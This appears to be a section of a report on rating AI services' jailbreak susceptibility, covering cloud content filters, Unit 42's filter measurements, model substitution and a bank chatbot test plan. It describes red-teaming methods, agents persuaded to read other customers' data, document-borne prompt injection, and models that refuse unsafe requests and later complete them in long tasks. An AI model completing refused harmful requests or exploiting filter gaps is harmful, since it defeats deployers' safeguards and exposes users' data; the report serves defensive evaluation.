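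The most specific advice is in *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft. It warns that how an evaluator combines several attempts at an item changes what the test measures, and recommends documenting the choice. It also recommends recording the provider, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

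Its advice on comparability is to score every model the same way, but to allow different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of. For jailbreaks, this would mean attacking each model with whatever works best on it. A leaderboard that uses the same attacks on every model estimates a different probability, and favors models whose weaknesses those attacks miss. Either approach can be reasonable, as long as the rater doesn't mix them.

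The network's document excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals, and the NIST draft focuses on capabilities. Someone rating jailbreak susceptibility can borrow from both documents but can't claim that following them makes a rating comparable.

### Red teaming that only looks for flaws

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their conditions to all red teaming. Much of it is done to find examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen kinds, and one reproducible example is enough to prove a flaw exists. When Amazon's researchers reported their technique for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could build a classifier to block it without knowing what share of attacks would have worked.

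The conditions matter once somebody uses such findings to rank models. If a red team finds twelve flaws in one model and five in another, the developers of both have something to fix. But the counts don't show that the first model is less safe, because the team may have spent more time on it or been luckier.

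## The same model on different cloud platforms

Two tests that name the same model may cover different systems. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of models sold as cloud services and divides a service into five layers: the trained model, the software that runs it, the interface that receives requests, the text the deployer's application puts together, and the output. The provider usually controls the first three and the deployer the fourth. A test of the bare model covers little beyond the first layer, so when a registry gives a service its model's rating, as Skyhigh's does, the rating leaves out most of the service.

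### Default filters

On Azure, Microsoft filters prompts and replies by default for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with the threshold at medium severity. A separate detector looks for jailbreaks in prompts. Customers can adjust all of this, but Microsoft lets only approved customers switch the content filters off for the models it sells directly. Microsoft's safety leaderboard tests models with the filters off, so its scores don't describe the default service.

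The defaults also depend on the model. In documentation from late 2025, Microsoft states that it provides no built-in content filter for Anthropic's Claude models at deployment, and that customers have to configure one themselves. Anthropic does run its own safety systems and reviews the content they flag, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Still, a GPT model and a Claude model in the same Azure account could have quite different filters even if the customer hasn't changed any settings.

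A customer who does change the settings could easily choose the wrong one, because the labels in Microsoft's overview of guardrails seem to be reversed. Microsoft describes the "Low" setting as flagging content of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest, but labels it "Least restrictive". "High" flags only the most severe content but is labelled "Most restrictive".

Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock Guardrails, and Google's is Model Armor. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, compared both with Azure's filter in their default configurations. Google Cloud also has separate safety documentation for Claude, cited in *Beyond Training* (2026), so customers there shouldn't assume that one set of defaults covers every model either.

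Enkrypt AI's *When Guardrails Bend* reports "significant gaps" after 2,160 attack attempts on filters from Azure, Bedrock and Meta. Enkrypt, which is also the rater behind Skyhigh's bands, sells a competing product, but the study supports testing the filter separately from the model.

### One model behind three filters

In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured how much the platform can matter. In early 2025, it ran the same model on three unnamed cloud platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting. It sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in other people's earlier tests.

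The table shows what the input filters blocked. The last column is the F1 score, which Wavestone also used. It combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{attacks blocked}}{2 \times \text{attacks blocked} + \text{false alarms} + \text{attacks missed}}$$

| | Jailbreak prompts blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
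| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 | 0.93 |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 | 0.62 |
| A filter that blocks everything | 123 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

Unit 42 then switched off the input filters. The model itself refused 109 of the jailbreak prompts on every platform, leaving 14 for the output filters to catch. The output filters on the three platforms stopped 9, 13 and 8 of these, so 5, 1 and 6 harmful answers got through.

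The bare model had an attack success rate of about 11%, but on Platform 2 the output filter alone cut it to 0.8%. A rater with a cut-off between those two figures would put the bare model and the Platform 2 service in different bands. The differences between the three platforms' output filters are less certain, because the confidence intervals for 5, 1 and 6 breaches in 123 tests overlap.

Unit 42's counts don't fully agree with each other. Platform 1's input filter missed 58 prompts in one table and 51 in another, and one table lists only three catches in total by the output filters. Palo Alto Networks also sells AI security products. But the discrepancies in the counts are far too small to explain the gap between blocking about half of the attacks and blocking over 90%.

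The results are for the strictest settings, so they don't show what a customer gets by default. They are also more than 18 months old and cover only single messages from a public collection. Because Unit 42 kept the platforms anonymous, a buyer can't use the results to choose one.

### False alarms

A service that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of 0%. Any rating of a whole service therefore also needs to include how often the service rejects harmless requests.

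Suppose a bank's chatbot gets 10,000 messages a day, and 10 of them are jailbreak attempts. At the rates Unit 42 measured, Platform 2's filter would block about 9 of the attempts and 60 harmless messages. Platform 3's filter would also block about 9 attempts, but it would block about 1,300 harmless messages, annoying over 20 times as many honest customers for almost no extra protection. This is a particular concern for a bank because 95 of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3's filter blocked in the test were maths questions.

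Banking questions do set off such filters. In *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum from May 2025, a user reports that Azure's filter blocked a question in Polish about the capital links that matter for credit concentration risk. The filter classified the question as a jailbreak but rated it safe in the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, writes that the default filters sometimes block legitimate text, especially if it contains personal information. Bank customers routinely provide such information. These reports show that such errors happen but not how often.

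The language of a prompt may also matter. Microsoft trained and tested the filters for its four harm categories on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. Polish isn't one of the eight, but this list of languages doesn't apply to the jailbreak detector that blocked the Polish question.

False alarms can also make a service less safe, because they give the deployer a reason to weaken the filters. In another answer on the forum, Din (2026) recommends switching off Azure's jailbreak detection to stop it blocking business prompts. A vendor that followed this advice would have a more helpful chatbot with one fewer safeguard, but the model's jailbreak rating would stay the same.

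### Tools and connected data

The filters can change again if the chatbot is an agent that can use tools. On Azure, an agent uses the model's guardrail unless the customer assigns it one of its own. The agent's guardrail then "fully overrides the model's guardrail", in Microsoft's words, even if the agent's is weaker. Azure scans what the agent sends to a tool, and what the tool sends back, only if the guardrail includes controls for those steps.

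A model's resistance to jailbreaks in conversation also doesn't reliably predict whether it will protect the data behind a tool. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested whether people could persuade agents to read another customer's data on the same system. Anthropic's Claude models defended well against this. Earlier GPT and Gemini models did much worse, but the GPT-5.6 models did about as well as Claude. A deployer that relies on the model to refuse could therefore lose or gain protection whenever the model changes.

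The study also tested a design in which the interface to the data enforced the limit. The interface refused the request in all 56 trials that used a pretext to ask for another customer's data. This protects the data much better because it works even if an attacker has fooled the model.

A model may also refuse an unsafe request at first, then complete it later in a long task. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did this after no more than 10% of their initial refusals, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Haiku 4.5 had one of the better scores on F5's CASI index, so a buyer who relied on that index to choose it for an agent could find it less safe than expected.

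### Which model answers

A service may also use a different model or version from the one a rater tested. On Azure, customers can give a Claude deployment any name. Some Claude models are available there in two versions, one hosted on Azure and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and only the second supports features such as code execution. A tester who uses one version may miss a weakness that involves a feature of the other.

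Some services send certain requests to another model. Claude Fable 5's classifiers, for example, pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a tester could attribute Opus's answer to Fable. Anthropic's own interface has an option to fall back to another model automatically, but Azure doesn't support it, so customers there have to program the fallback themselves. The same blocked request could therefore return an error on one platform and an answer on another.

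Providers could also replace a model without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines this as model substitution, whether or not the provider does it on purpose. A cheaper model from the same family would be one example. Zhou and colleagues state the customer's side of the bargain as a condition. For every request $x$,

$$D(S(x),\ M^*(x)) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of possible responses from the service, with their probabilities, and $M^*(x)$ is the same for the promised model. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance for harmless differences between machines.

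A customer needs many replies to check this. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit in which researchers compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) with the Llama weights Meta had published. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the published model.

A difference between platforms doesn't prove that a provider cheated. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, sorted 36 endpoints for two open-weight models by how they served the models. Ten either stored the model's weights at very low precision to save money, inserted a system prompt of their own, or ignored the customer's temperature setting. All ten might count as honest, but any of these choices could affect how easily the model is jailbroken.

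The *API-TAIL* test looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for the temperature the provider seems to use, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, which cost under $0.16, it detected substitution in 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints that used only the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. It failed to detect any substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

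The test requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't verify closed models. For those, Zhou and colleagues note that a customer can only compare a service's responses with its earlier ones. That would reveal a change, but not whether the service was running the promised model to begin with.

### How much this changes a jailbreak result

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated jailbreak tests through unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developers don't offer them. Of the 24 endpoints checked from three resellers, 11 seemed to run a different model from the one advertised.

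An endpoint with the right model could still give a different safety result. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check. Under one attack, the official version had a harmfulness score of 0.90 on a scale where higher is worse, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. The resellers' versions were also less accurate on medical exam questions, at about 37% compared with 84% for the official version, so their lower harmfulness may reflect worse answers instead of better safeguards. Under another attack, GPT-5 mini's harmfulness score rose from 0.01 to 0.05 at one reseller, though a difference that small could be chance.

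Zhang and colleagues excluded official channels such as Azure, so their results aren't evidence that the large platforms swap models. The results matter more for small vendors in a registry, which might buy access from an unofficial reseller.

An openly announced new version can also change the result. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four families of open models and found that a combined safety score typically moved by about 7.5 points (one standard deviation) from one release to the next. The study covers only eight transitions, and its score isn't specific to jailbreaks, but a shift of that size could easily move a model into a different risk band. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. A customer therefore can't assume that an upgrade makes a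 service more cautious.

### What outside testers can reach

Independent researchers could test finished services instead of models. Unit 42 did this with consumer AI products and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks in some way. But such tests are hard to run on a large scale. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models because developers often change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful requests frequently got the researchers' accounts suspended. Suspensions can also bias the results, since a test that ends early may miss the attacks that were most likely to work. MLCommons found that some providers' terms also forbid such tests.

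Outsiders also can't see all the safeguards. If a service refuses a request, the refusal could come from the model, the platform's filter or the developer's own classifier. Azure makes the source a little easier to identify, because it returns an error naming the content category when its filter blocks a request. Without that information, a tester can measure the whole service but can't tell which safeguard caused a refusal, or what would happen if the deployer changed one of them.

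Government testers get much better access. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised US government partners, including CAISI, early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised computing power and staff to work with their testers. Outside researchers got a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where they can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the released model. The programme doesn't let them find out how often attacks succeed against each layer.

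The UK's AISI also tests some safeguards before release, but it depends on developers for access and, as with GPT-5.5, may not get to check the final version.

Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith and report what they find. This would remove the risk to researchers' accounts and make larger tests practical. Developers could still hide safeguards and make updates without announcing them, so researchers would also need a fixed version to test and a record of which safeguards were switched on.

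### A bank's chatbot with a "medium" rating

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on Azure, and a registry gives it a "medium" jailbreak rating because of its model. The chatbot has a system prompt that limits it to banking, retrieves documents about the bank's products, and can look up a customer's balance. The rater tested none of these, and Microsoft itself advises customers to do their own testing of its filters. The bank would have to cover at least the following, using a copy of the chatbot with invented customers:

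| What to test | How | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions | Send 1,000 typical questions in all the languages customers use, including sums and personal details | The chatbot refuses, or a filter blocks the question |
| The bank's own rules | Ask for things it shouldn't provide, such as investment tips or help with fraud, first plainly and then with attacks that adapt over several messages | Staff find that the answer breaks a written rule |
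| Account access | Log in as one invented customer and try to get another's balance | The lookup goes through, whatever the chatbot writes |
| Documents | Put a harmless instruction in a document that the chatbot retrieves | The chatbot follows it |
| Filters | Repeat the attacks with different filter settings | A stricter setting blocks more customers but hardly any more attacks |

Before it runs the attacks, the bank should record the model version, hosting option, filter settings, system prompt and tools, and ask its provider for permission. It should also save the error codes, which show whether Azure's filter or something else stopped a request.

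The bank doesn't need thousands of attacks to learn something useful. If 6 of 300 succeed, the success rate is 2%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. For account access, the bank shouldn't accept any rate above zero. If a lookup for the wrong customer ever succeeds, the bank should make the account software check who is logged in, because a better system prompt would only make the failure rarer.

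The bank can leave weapons out of its tests, because its staff couldn't judge the answers and the requests might get its account suspended. For weapons, it has to rely on the developer and specialist testers.

It would then need to repeat a fixed part of the test regularly and after any change to the model, prompt, tools or filters. A change of filter is easy to miss, because on Azure a newly assigned guardrail "takes effect immediately" and the model's name stays the same. A rise from 6 to 10 successful attacks in 300 could be chance, but a rise to 20 would be a reason to find out what had changed.
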